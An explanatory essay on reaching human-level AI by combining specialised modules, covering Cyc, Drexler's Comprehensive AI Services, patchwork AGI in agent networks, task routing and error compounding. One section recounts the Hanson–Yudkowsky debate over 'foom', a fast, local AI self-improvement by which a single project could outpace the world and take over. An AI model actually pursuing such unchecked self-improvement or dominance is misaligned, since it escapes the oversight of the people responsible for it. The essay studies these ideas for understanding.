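# Reaching human-level AI by adding specialised modules one at a time, and whether "AGI" would still mark a milestone

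## The idea of reaching human level one capability at a time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at practically all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has defined it in almost those words, according to Science Friday's *What Is AGI*, though many people in the field use the term differently. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. For decades the field produced mostly narrow systems, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term AGI as an attempt to get back to the original goal in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

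One view is that developers will get from narrow AI to AGI by adding capabilities one at a time, not through a single breakthrough, until people keep only a few advantages over machines and later none. A module is any part that adds one capability to a larger system, such as a separate model, a tool like a search engine, a memory store, or a skill that developers train into an existing model. The main alternative is a monolithic model, which is a single neural network that handles many kinds of task itself. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training on examples, not from rules somebody wrote. The two approaches overlap, since a monolithic model can also pick up skills one at a time.

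Suppose cognitive work consisted of exactly ten abilities, and a competent person scored 1 on each. A system might score 3 on programming, mathematics, translation, reading medical scans, drafting contracts, chess, weather forecasting and persuasive writing, but 0.6 on learning a new job over several months and on telling what colleagues want from half-finished remarks. If any score above 1 counts as superhuman, the system is superhuman at eight abilities and worse than a person at two. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, particularly when the tasks a system fails look no harder than the ones it does well.

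The system's average score is (8 × 3 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 2.52, about two and a half times the human score. It is still not AGI, because AGI requires even the lowest score to reach human level. Tripling the eight high scores would raise the average above 7 but bring the system no closer to AGI. In *AI Architecture*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses a looser definition that requires only human level at most of a wide range of abilities, which the imagined system already meets.

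Real abilities do not divide neatly into ten, and they have no common scale. Equal weights also hide the fact that a gap in learning new jobs matters far more than a gap in chess, because learning a new job is a way of gaining other abilities.

### Three claims that can come apart

People who expect AI to reach human level piece by piece tend to make three claims: (1) that general ability can come from adding one capability after another; (2) that the last human advantages may take a long time to disappear; and (3) that by the time they do, "AGI" will no longer mark anything important, because systems far better than people in most fields will already have changed the world. These claims are compatible, but any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

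Suppose engineers add a ninth module to the imagined system in March and a tenth in October. The system has then gained general ability one module at a time, but the remaining human advantages lasted only seven months. If the October module lets the system learn new jobs, the date also matters a great deal, because an employer could give the system any role from then on.

Or suppose one enormous network acquires the eight abilities together in a single training run, but no added module can supply the other two. AI systems lack those two for forty years, until somebody finds a new way of training. In this case the human advantages last, adding modules one at a time has failed, and the arrival of AGI is still a great event, because those two abilities had kept people in charge of the work.

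"AGI" could also fail to mark a meaningful milestone if all abilities improved quickly at once. A new insight might lift a monolithic model from 0.5 to 5 on every ability within a few weeks. "AGI" would then refer to a brief moment partway through that rise, and historians would care more about the rise as a whole. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has taken a roughly similar position. Science Friday reports him as saying that AGI would come sooner than expected and matter much less than people think.

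The claims are linked in one way. The longer humans keep their last advantages over AI, the more time its superhuman abilities have to take effect first, and the less the final step may change. How much less depends on which abilities come last, and we can't work that out from the ten-ability picture.

### Early machines made of parts

The idea that a mind might consist of many small parts is nearly as old as AI. In the 1950s, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, an image-recognition system whose modules he pictured as demons shrieking for attention. His contemporary Allen Newell preferred to picture mathematicians solving a problem together around a blackboard, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. Hearsay II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s, used this blackboard design. One program might write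 up a guess at a syllable, another a word that would fit the syllable, and another a phrase that would fit the word. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) summarised the design as many small procedures that are triggered by shared data and change that data in turn.

When modules compete to be heard or share a blackboard, they don't need a central controller to assign the work. This is a practical advantage because finding the best division of labour among many parts is an NP-hard problem, which can take prohibitively long to solve. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extended the idea to all human thought, describing it as the work of a great many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone.

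These designs dealt mainly with how parts should communicate. Douglas Lenat thought machines were held back by how little they knew, and in 1984 he launched Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the method as stating facts about the world in logic and having the machine combine them to draw conclusions. From "birds are animals" and "animals need food", it could work out that birds need food. Lenat predicted that, with enough knowledge entered this way, the system would start to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

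According to Liu's essay *Cyc*, the project took forty years, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce 30 million rules, and Liu found no evidence that it had achieved general intelligence. An extract from the essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) describes how Lenat kept predicting an imminent breakthrough. Each rule cost less than seven dollars. The most serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach general intelligence by accumulation is that these rules together did not give Cyc the ability to acquire more.

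Learned systems overtook both blackboard systems and rule-based systems, partly because nobody has to write the rules for a network that learns from text or pictures. Another reason is that a single network can be trained as a whole. Training usually relies on backpropagation, which traces an error in the output back through the calculation to find out which numbers to change. The trace requires smooth steps, so it is broken by a hard choice, such as sending a problem to one module and ignoring the rest. A collection of modules with switches between them therefore needs an additional technique. The transformer, the network design behind large language models, uses soft attention instead, which might give one option 80 per cent of the weight and another 20, so that the error signal reaches both. Separately trained modules also develop different internal representations, which somebody has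 to translate. Modules returned later as tools that developers attach to language models and in proposals such as Eric Drexler's, which treats advanced AI as a collection of services, but by then the modules themselves were learned systems.

### Many small innovations or a few deep ones

Lenat concluded that most of the big ideas were already known and that the remaining work was collecting knowledge. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this, and were already arguing about it on a mailing list in September 1998. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at building AI as anyone else. Because this is far from true, he inferred that progress in AI depends on many small insights that take years to gather. Yudkowsky answered that general relativity fits in two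 sentences and also takes years to understand. He granted that small insights matter, but thought Lenat had had great success with one large idea and then failed with many small ones.

The argument resumed on Hanson's blog in 2008, now focused more narrowly on whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. By then Yudkowsky worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected such a jump, which he called "foom". He thought it would take weeks or hours and would be local, meaning that it would happen inside one project while the rest of the world made little progress by comparison.

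In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson replied by asking when a small team with self-improving tools had ever done anything like it. The nearest case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen the future in remarkable detail, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

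Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because improving a tool helps a team only in proportion to the tool's share of the team's performance. If a team makes a tool 50 per cent better, and the tool accounts for 5 per cent of the team's performance, the team gains 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25 per cent. A better way of editing text does not improve the part of the brain that thinks of the sentences. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would be improving something that accounts for a large share of its performance. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but objected that economies are full of loops in which one improvement feeds another, and that none of them had let a single party take over the world.

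In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate that year, Hanson (2011) said the disagreement came down to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights about thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's evidence for large chunks included the gap between people and chimpanzees, whose brains are built on much the same plan. Hanson attributed that gap to culture, which brings almost no benefit until a species can store and pass on enough of it and then brings an enormous one, so modest changes in the brain would be enough to explain the gap. He also relied on studies of innovation, which find that most of the value comes from many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he described intelligence as a large set of tools, none of them fully general. He said his view would shift if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance,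 or signs of an important difference in architecture between human and other primate brains.

A large language model looks like a candidate for the first, but Hanson did not accept it as one. In *AI Architecture* he judged the recent advances exciting but within the normal range of variation. He also proposed building a dataset of AI designs to track such jumps, which suggests that he was still judging that range by impression.

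### Who was nearer the mark

The most careful scoring is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong that searches some 700 pages of debate for predictions that events have since tested. It gives Yudkowsky the better score on the Cyc database. Hanson had admired Cyc's size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky had proposed replacing every English word in the database with a random symbol to see what the machine could still do. A chess computer would play as before after such a change, but he thought Cyc would know almost nothing. No leading system has needed Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky also did better on which technology would come first, since Hanson had slightly favoured emulations, which are scans of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point and adds that the AI researcher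 Paul Christiano has taken over the case for gradual progress.

Hanson was closer to right about computing power, and the reviewer gives this more weight. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. The modern boom began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to make a neural network far bigger, and most progress since has relied on more hardware. Hanson also expected designs to converge, so that one group's improvements would help the others, while Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the group that made them. Most of the field then settled on the transformer. Some readers dispute that this supports Hanson, pointing out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse little of the old one.

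The review does not name a winner on the number of insights needed. Altman has described GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as better than its predecessor, GPT-3, in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the idea behind the transformer is very simple and that the rest was mostly computing power. Yudkowsky has claimed that GPT-3 generalised more widely, and from a simpler design, than even he had argued it would. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear forecast of that sort and could not find one, but did find Yudkowsky arguing that a machine could not do humanlike biology research without a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. If that is right, adding specialised modules one at a time runs into trouble with difficult jobs like this one.

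It is hard to judge whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was more accurate, partly because they disagreed about both how improvements arrive and what the finished machine looks like, and someone could be right about one and wrong about the other. Hanson's account of how improvements arrive has held up well, since progress has come from many contributors, cheaper hardware, and a vast stock of human writing for the models to learn from. But the resulting machine looks more like Yudkowsky's. One network learned both poetry and programming from the same text, without anyone having to build a module for each. Hanson's better record on how progress happens is therefore weak evidence that AGI will consist of separate parts.

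## How separate modules could add up to general ability

Cyc's rules never added up to a system that could acquire more rules, and any plan to reach general ability by adding modules has to avoid the same failure. The plan needs a way to find the right module for each task and a way to get a new one when no existing module is suitable. It also has to handle tasks that need several modules, which may interfere with each other.

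### Services as tiles over a space of tasks

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a design called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is an AI capability described by the task it performs, such as translating a sentence, regardless of how it is built. One large network could provide several services, and a single service could use several networks joined by ordinary code.

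Drexler started from the way people organise difficult work. Hardly anyone could design, finance and run a chemical plant alone, but a company can by employing chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers. These specialists can also train at the same time, because learning chemistry doesn't require knowing accounting. Drexler expected machine learning to develop the same way. He pointed to a 2017 translation system that used a design called a mixture of experts, with thousands of small networks and a managing component that selected a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. The developers didn't assign specialisms to the small networks, but during training the networks came to handle different features of grammar and meaning. This example is only modest support for separate modules, because the developers trained the whole system together.

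Drexler suggested using geometry to keep track of which service does what in a system with a vast number of them. He imagined a task space in which similar tasks lie close together, so that translating a French novel is near translating a French newspaper and far from steering a drone. Each service is a tile covering part of this space. Broader services have larger tiles, and gaps between tiles represent tasks that no service can perform yet. Many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a few large ones, so a system could be general even if every service in it were narrow.

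This picture could work in practice if a computer can turn each task and each service into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position or direction in space. Neural networks already turn text and images into vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, and they learn to give similar items similar vectors. They can also learn to place two kinds of item in one space, such as photographs of food near the matching recipes. Drexler wanted to train a shared space for tasks and services. A vector in it would capture the type of task, its subject, the output the user needs, and constraints such as speed. In a well-trained space, the distance between a task and a service would predict how well the service performs the task.

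The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*, it is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|),

where *t* · *s* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |*t*| is the length of *t*. If both vectors have length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and we can ignore it. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

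In a simplified version, three dimensions represent language, images and physical movement, though dimensions in real systems rarely have such clear meanings. The system has a text translator, an image classifier and a service that translates signs in photographs. One user wants a photographed menu translated, and another wants a robot to fold a shirt.

| Service | Vector | Score for the menu, (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Score for the shirt, (0, 0, 1) |
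|---|---|---|---|
| Text translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Image classifier | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sign translator | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |

The sign translator's score for the menu is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the highest of the three, so the system uses it. The translator has never processed a menu, but menus are similar enough to signs. The shirt scores 0 with every existing service, so the system needs a new module for it.

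Some module always scores highest, even if it fits the task badly, so the system also needs a cut-off below which it treats a task as a gap. Folding a shirt according to written instructions might have the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). That scores 0.60 with the text translator, the same as the image classifier scored for the menu, although the translator can't fold the shirt. A sensible system would separate the reading from the folding and look for another module to do the folding. Complete mismatches are easier to spot in realistic spaces, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always score close to 0.

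Searching a large collection this way takes little computation. Drexler cited a method that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Software for choosing tools now works in much the way he suggested. *MagicSelector* (2026) describes a system that can break a request into small tasks, rank the available tools for each by cosine similarity, and pass the shortlist to a slower model to examine more closely, because running that model on every tool would take too much computation.

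### Filling the gaps

In Drexler's design, a task that no existing service covers goes to a second layer of services, which build new ones. They rely on metalearning, or learning how to learn new tasks efficiently. They cover a wide range of tasks but respond slowly, since the first person to ask for something new has to wait while the system gathers data and trains a network. If an existing service nearly fits the task, adjusting its trained network can shorten the wait. Once built, the new service works like any other. If metalearning fails too, the task goes to a deeper and still slower layer that does AI research, searching through possible network designs, training methods and data sets for something that will work.

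Drexler concluded that a set of services that can keep extending itself in this way already is general artificial intelligence. He thought it differed from the usual idea of AGI mainly in dropping the assumption that a general intelligence must be a single agent. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He also separated learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems, which the expert could still do after losing the ability to learn. In CAIS, the finished services supply the competence and the services that build them do the learning.

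This approach depends almost entirely on the builders. Without them, the system is Cyc with better parts, able to do only what people have added. If the builders can fill any gap, the system is general almost by definition, but the builders must then solve the hard problem of general learning. Drexler replied that building can itself be divided among narrower services, such as one that recommends network designs and another that selects algorithms. In the talk, he noted that automated systems were already designing some neural networks better than human experts could.

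That is an achievement, but in those cases people had already chosen the task, the data and the measure of success. Someone starting a new job has to work out much of this alone, partly from colleagues' half-finished remarks. If a builder needs a clear description of the gap before it can start, people would still have to do this kind of learning.

Cost could also keep gaps open. If a new service costs $10,000 to build and handles 100,000 tasks, construction adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If only two people ever need the service, it adds $5,000 per person, and they will probably hire a human instead. A system that could in principle fill every gap might therefore leave many rare tasks to humans while building new services remains expensive.

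### General ability from a network of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers a version of CAIS that could arise without anyone planning it. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general alone. An agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as searching the web or running code.

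Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the work among the other agents. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in the figures and news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In the example, none of the four could have produced the report alone.

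But a developer could also give one agent a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, and ask it to do everything. The example shows how skills can be combined, but it is less clear on why they should belong to different agents. Tomašev and colleagues' case for separate agents is mostly economic. They argue that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses pick something cheaper that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still be slightly cheaper.

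Whether a specialist model is cheaper than a top general model depends on what mistakes cost. Say the top model processes an invoice for 10 cents, and a specialist does it for 1 cent but gets an extra 2 per cent of invoices wrong. If each mistake costs $2 to fix, the specialist's real price is 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 5 cents, which is still cheaper. At $10 per mistake, its real price rises to 21 cents and the top model is cheaper. We should therefore expect specialists to take over routine work first. Their lower price is a weaker reason to expect them in work where errors are expensive. Critics of the modular route add that a single model may be more efficient overall.

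Specialisation can also come from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of managing its context. A harness that leads a model step by step through medical records may make it better at that task and worse at others. Two agents with the same model can therefore have different strengths.

These agents are useful to each other only if they can communicate. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardises messages between agents. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools separately would take 10,000 pieces of custom software. With a shared standard, it would take 250, one for each agent and tool. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

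Separate modules may not add up to general ability quickly. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first had to spend heavily on reorganising, so measured productivity dipped for a while before it rose. If agents remain awkward to deploy, the network of agents will stay sparse, and general ability will come later or not at all. If standards make deployment much easier, the network could grow dense very fast.

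General ability could then emerge slowly, as people add agents with new skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. For example, the agents in a network might together be able to perform 95 of 100 kinds of task, while the current orchestrator finds a working combination of agents for only 60. A new orchestrator that finds combinations for 90 would immediately let the network perform 30 more kinds of task, without any agent improving. This is the clearest way in which adding one module could produce a sudden jump, and tests of the individual agents would not reveal it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network might manage without a central orchestrator if agents could look each other up in directories and buy the skills they lack. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also considers networks of agents that are each already general, which might form fully automated corporations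 far more capable than any member.

Some of the parts may be people, since a network that lacks an ability could hire a person who has it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this threatens to make the idea trivial, because almost any system looks general with a capable human inside. They would still call such a network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work while people do only narrow or physical jobs. But if AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, even a narrow job can reveal a gap in the network's abilities if it requires thinking, such as judging whether a contract is fair, whereas hiring someone to carry a box does not.

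It might be hard to tell when such a network had become general. A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many companies has no release date, and perhaps nobody in charge of testing it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also track the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They do not say how wide the range of subjects must be, so two observers with the same data could disagree about whether patchwork AGI had arrived.

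### Sending a task to the wrong module

Both proposals rely on sending each task to a module that can do it. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this is, using nearly 10,000 real agents from places such as OpenAI's GPT store. They ran agents on thousands of tasks, had a language model grade the answers, and checked whether various search methods could find the agents that had succeeded. For concrete requests, only 38 per cent of the best method's top five suggestions could do the job. For broad descriptions of a goal, the best figure was 23 per cent.

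The true figures may be somewhat better, because Wu and colleagues ran only the 20 most promising agents on each request, and a capable agent outside that group could have counted as a miss. Most of the search methods also compared the request with developers' descriptions of their agents, and agents with similar descriptions can differ a lot in quality. Drexler wanted distances that reflect actual performance, which are harder to obtain. The results therefore count against the simpler, description-based version of his idea more than against the idea itself.

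One remedy is to give each candidate a short trial before choosing. The benefit Wu and colleagues measured was modest, although they call it substantial. With trials, three of the four ranking methods got between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent better at ordering the top five agents for broad goals, and the fourth, which used GPT-5.2, got 2.7 per cent worse.

One problem is that an agent may have a dozen tools but only one description. *Agent-as-a-Graph* (2025) argues that most existing methods can miss the right tool because the description of the agent that owns it sounds irrelevant.

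Even with good descriptions, the geometry causes a problem when a task needs several services at once. Suppose a task needs the text translator and the image classifier from the earlier example, but not the sign translator. If the task scores *a* with the text translator and *b* with the image classifier, both above zero, it scores 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* with the sign translator, which is at least 1.4 times the smaller of *a* and *b*. So the sign translator always pushes one of the two useful services out of the top two.

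Rearranging the vectors or adding dimensions would help, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a minimum for how many dimensions it takes. If a collection has *n* items, and every possible group of *k* items must come out on top for some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the group and the rest, then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

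*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* items. The proof works because each group needs its own query vector, these vectors have to keep a certain distance from each other, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many. With 10,000 items and γ = 0.1, groups of ten require at least 33 dimensions and groups of a thousand require 1,354.

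The theorem's minimum for 100 items in groups of two is 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues found that more than 18 were needed even when a computer could adjust the vectors freely to fit the test. They studied document search, but the same geometry applies to services. I don't expect this to be a serious obstacle for services, since few tasks need a thousand of them at once, and large search systems already use hundreds of dimensions. An orchestrator can also avoid the problem by splitting the task first and finding one service for each piece.

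Another option is to give each item several vectors. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank everything correctly, while a set of vectors per item stays manageable. An agent could then have a separate vector for each thing it can do, which would also make its individual tools easier to find.

Routing tasks to the right module gets harder as modules are added. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that systems of specialised agents are a likely path to AGI, but their analysis includes this problem. For a neural network that chooses among *K* agents after training on *N* examples, their bound on the rate of wrong choices grows with √(*K*/*N*). Going from 10 agents to 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger, unless the router is trained on a hundred times as many examples. Decision-tree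 routers cope better with large numbers of agents but worse with complicated boundaries between tasks.

Liao and colleagues conclude that total error follows a U shape as the number of agents grows. With too few agents, none is specialised enough, and with too many, wrong choices outweigh the benefits of specialisation. In their formula, however, the part of the error that comes from the specialists also rises with the number of agents if the hardest piece of work stays equally hard. The U shape therefore appears only if dividing the work more finely makes the hardest piece easier, which isn't the case for some tasks.

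### Tasks that do not divide

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 set-ups, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In financial analysis, single agents averaged 34.9 per cent and teams with an orchestrator averaged 63.1 per cent, a relative improvement of about 81 per cent. One agent could look into news and regulation while another read company filings and a third studied the firm's operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

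The results reversed on planning tasks in Minecraft. Single agents averaged 56.8 per cent, while the best kind of team scored 34.6 per cent and the worst scored 17 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up effort that should have gone into the task.

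A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, whereas agents in a team have to condense what they have seen into messages to each other. This does little harm when the parts of a task are independent, but when each step depends on the details of all the earlier ones, the messages leave out things that turn out to matter. Across the six sets of tasks that Kim and colleagues used, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average.

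Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The models in the study were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, and stronger models pass that mark more often, so teams may now help with fewer tasks. But the study varied how agents communicated, not how specialised they were, so we can learn little from it about teams in which one member has an ability the others lack. A language model that plays chess badly will do better if a chess engine chooses its moves, even if the two communicate clumsily.

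### Errors that compound

A job that passes through many modules can fail at any of them. Liao and colleagues model a chain's chance of success as the product of each step's chance of success, given the steps before it. If each of ten steps works 95 per cent of the time, the chain works 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it works about 90 per cent of the time, so small improvements in each module greatly improve the whole. Routing mistakes lower the success rate further. If each step goes to the right module only 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong module always fails, modules that are 95 per cent reliable complete all ten steps about 21 per cent of the time.

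The same arithmetic applies to a single model that works through ten steps. Modules do better overall if specialists are more reliable at each step and the handovers between them don't introduce enough errors to cancel that advantage. If a general model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, specialists get it right 99 per cent of the time, and every step also involves a handover, the specialists lose their lead once more than about 4 per cent of handovers fail, because 0.99 × 0.96 is roughly 0.95.

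Simply multiplying success rates can underestimate a chain's reliability. It assumes a 95 per cent chance of success at every step of every job, but failures may cluster in a few difficult jobs. In the extreme case, every module fails on the same 5 per cent of jobs and succeeds on the rest. Each step is then still 95 per cent reliable on average, and so is the whole chain.

Modules can also check each other's work. If a checker catches four out of five failures, never rejects good work, and sends each failure it catches back for one more attempt, a step's success rate rises from 95 to 98.8 per cent. A chain of ten such steps then succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, up from 60. Liao and colleagues recommend placing checks after long chains and before critical decisions.

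Kim and colleagues found some evidence that checking helps. They estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator that reviewed the work. They based these figures on transcripts, which they analysed for the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

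A checker catches fewer failures if it makes the same mistakes as the module it is checking. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that many agents in a network may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But a copy is also likely to miss what the original missed. If the checker in the ten-step chain caught one in five failures instead of four in five, the chain would succeed about 66 per cent of the time, barely better than with no checker.

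## Separate modules or one general model

A chain of modules can fail when one module hands work to the next, and a single general model avoids these handovers. Drexler expected the advantages of specialisation to outweigh such failures. In January 2019, several of his first readers disagreed, in large part about efficiency.

### The case against separate services

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected AI services to come first and a general agent to outperform them later. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah granted that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computation. But he said that wherever researchers had managed to train one network end to end, from raw input to final output, it had worked better. He had seen this happen in computer vision and language processing, and thought robotics was going the same way.

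A speech translator shows why this might happen. Engineers could build it from two modules, one that turns sound into text and one that translates the text. The first module drops the speaker's tone of voice because the text doesn't record it, so the second can't distinguish a sarcastic "great" from a sincere one. If the engineers instead train one network on the whole job, training uses errors in the final translation to adjust how the network processes sound, so it can learn to keep the tone.

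Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, added in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. His example was the essay itself. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and it kept changing as he wrote. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, it isn't clear what the first would send to the second.

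Even if tasks split, people use the same mental faculties for most of them, so Ngo expected merging services that need similar faculties to be more efficient. Suppose 100 services each need 80 units of training in understanding people and 20 units in their own specialism. Training them separately takes 10,000 units, while a merged system needs 80 + 100 × 20 = 2,080. But a shared module for understanding people that all 100 services could call would save just as much. The argument therefore favours one model only if the shared faculty is hard to separate from its uses, as it was in Ngo's essay.

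Ngo also thought the orchestrator would itself be general. Someone or something has to combine the modules for tasks nobody planned for, and doing this well takes a broad understanding of the world. Drexler could divide the orchestrator into services too, but the dispute would then be about how well the divided version would compete with an undivided one.

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, but he wasn't arguing that AGI can't be modular. People don't know how the best cognitive structures work, so he expected a system that learns its own structure to do better. Without the requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service. He agreed with Drexler about the order of events, and found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well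 before any single system could do nearly everything.

Two months later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that people often cite against modular designs. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. At that rate, a design that is worth a fourfold increase in computation loses its lead after four years, unless it can also use the cheaper computation.

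Sutton's lesson is about where a system's knowledge comes from, not how many networks it has. Cyc is a clear example of what he warned against, because people wrote its rules. His warning doesn't apply to a collection of learned modules with a learned router, and Drexler wanted automated services to build most of the modules in CAIS. The lesson counts against CAIS mainly to the extent that people fix the boundaries between tasks in advance.

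### Why firms don't do everything themselves

Hanson thought Drexler's critics were repeating an old mistake about business. Marx and Engels had expected each industry to fall to a monopolist, and the monopolists to merge into a few enormous firms. Hanson wrote that most scholars today don't expect this, even without regulation, because of what economists call the make-or-buy decision. A firm tends to make what it has to coordinate closely with its main decisions or can't easily describe in a contract, and to buy the rest. A furniture maker designs its own chairs because the designers talk to the workshop every day, but hires an outside lawyer for the two days a year it needs one. Smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a reason to be big.

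In these terms, the critics thought services were lumpy, meaning that some large sets of tasks are much cheaper to do together. Hanson didn't deny that such lumps could exist, but he complained that people worried about AI ignored what was already known about lumps from business and software, including how often people overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much structure. He granted that machine learning had produced systems with less visible structure than the ones they replaced, but expected systems of far wider scope to need much more structure.

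The comparison with firms works well for running costs. Using a model large enough to prove theorems to sort invoices is expensive, just as it is expensive to keep a lawyer on full salary for two days of advice. Large firms also struggle partly because employees have their own interests and because head office can't know everything its departments know. These limits may not apply to a network, which has no employees.

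The larger difference is transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better at another. Hiring a chemist doesn't make a firm's accountants better at accounting, but training a network on chemistry papers may make it better at reading company accounts, because both kinds of text teach it about language and numbers. If transfer is strong, merging tasks brings a benefit that merging firms doesn't, and the lumps could be very large.

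### What foundation models changed

In February 2019, a month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors were foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on examples of the task, or by describing the task to it in words.

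This changed the economics of services. Suppose automating each of 1,000 tasks from scratch costs $10 million, for a total of $10 billion. Developers could instead spend $5 billion on a foundation model and $1 million adapting it to each task, for a total of $6 billion. After the first $5 billion, the separate approach has automated 500 tasks and the shared approach none. The shared approach then automates all 1,000 for another $1 billion, so most of its abilities arrive close together. Hanson expected progress to come in small pieces, but a foundation model can combine many of them into one large advance.

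Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and accepted part of this. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology, the language model, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that putting so many functions into one system would be too complex. In his revised view, general ability makes it easier to specialise, and he noted that companies still adapt general models to narrow jobs because the adapted models are often cheaper and more reliable.

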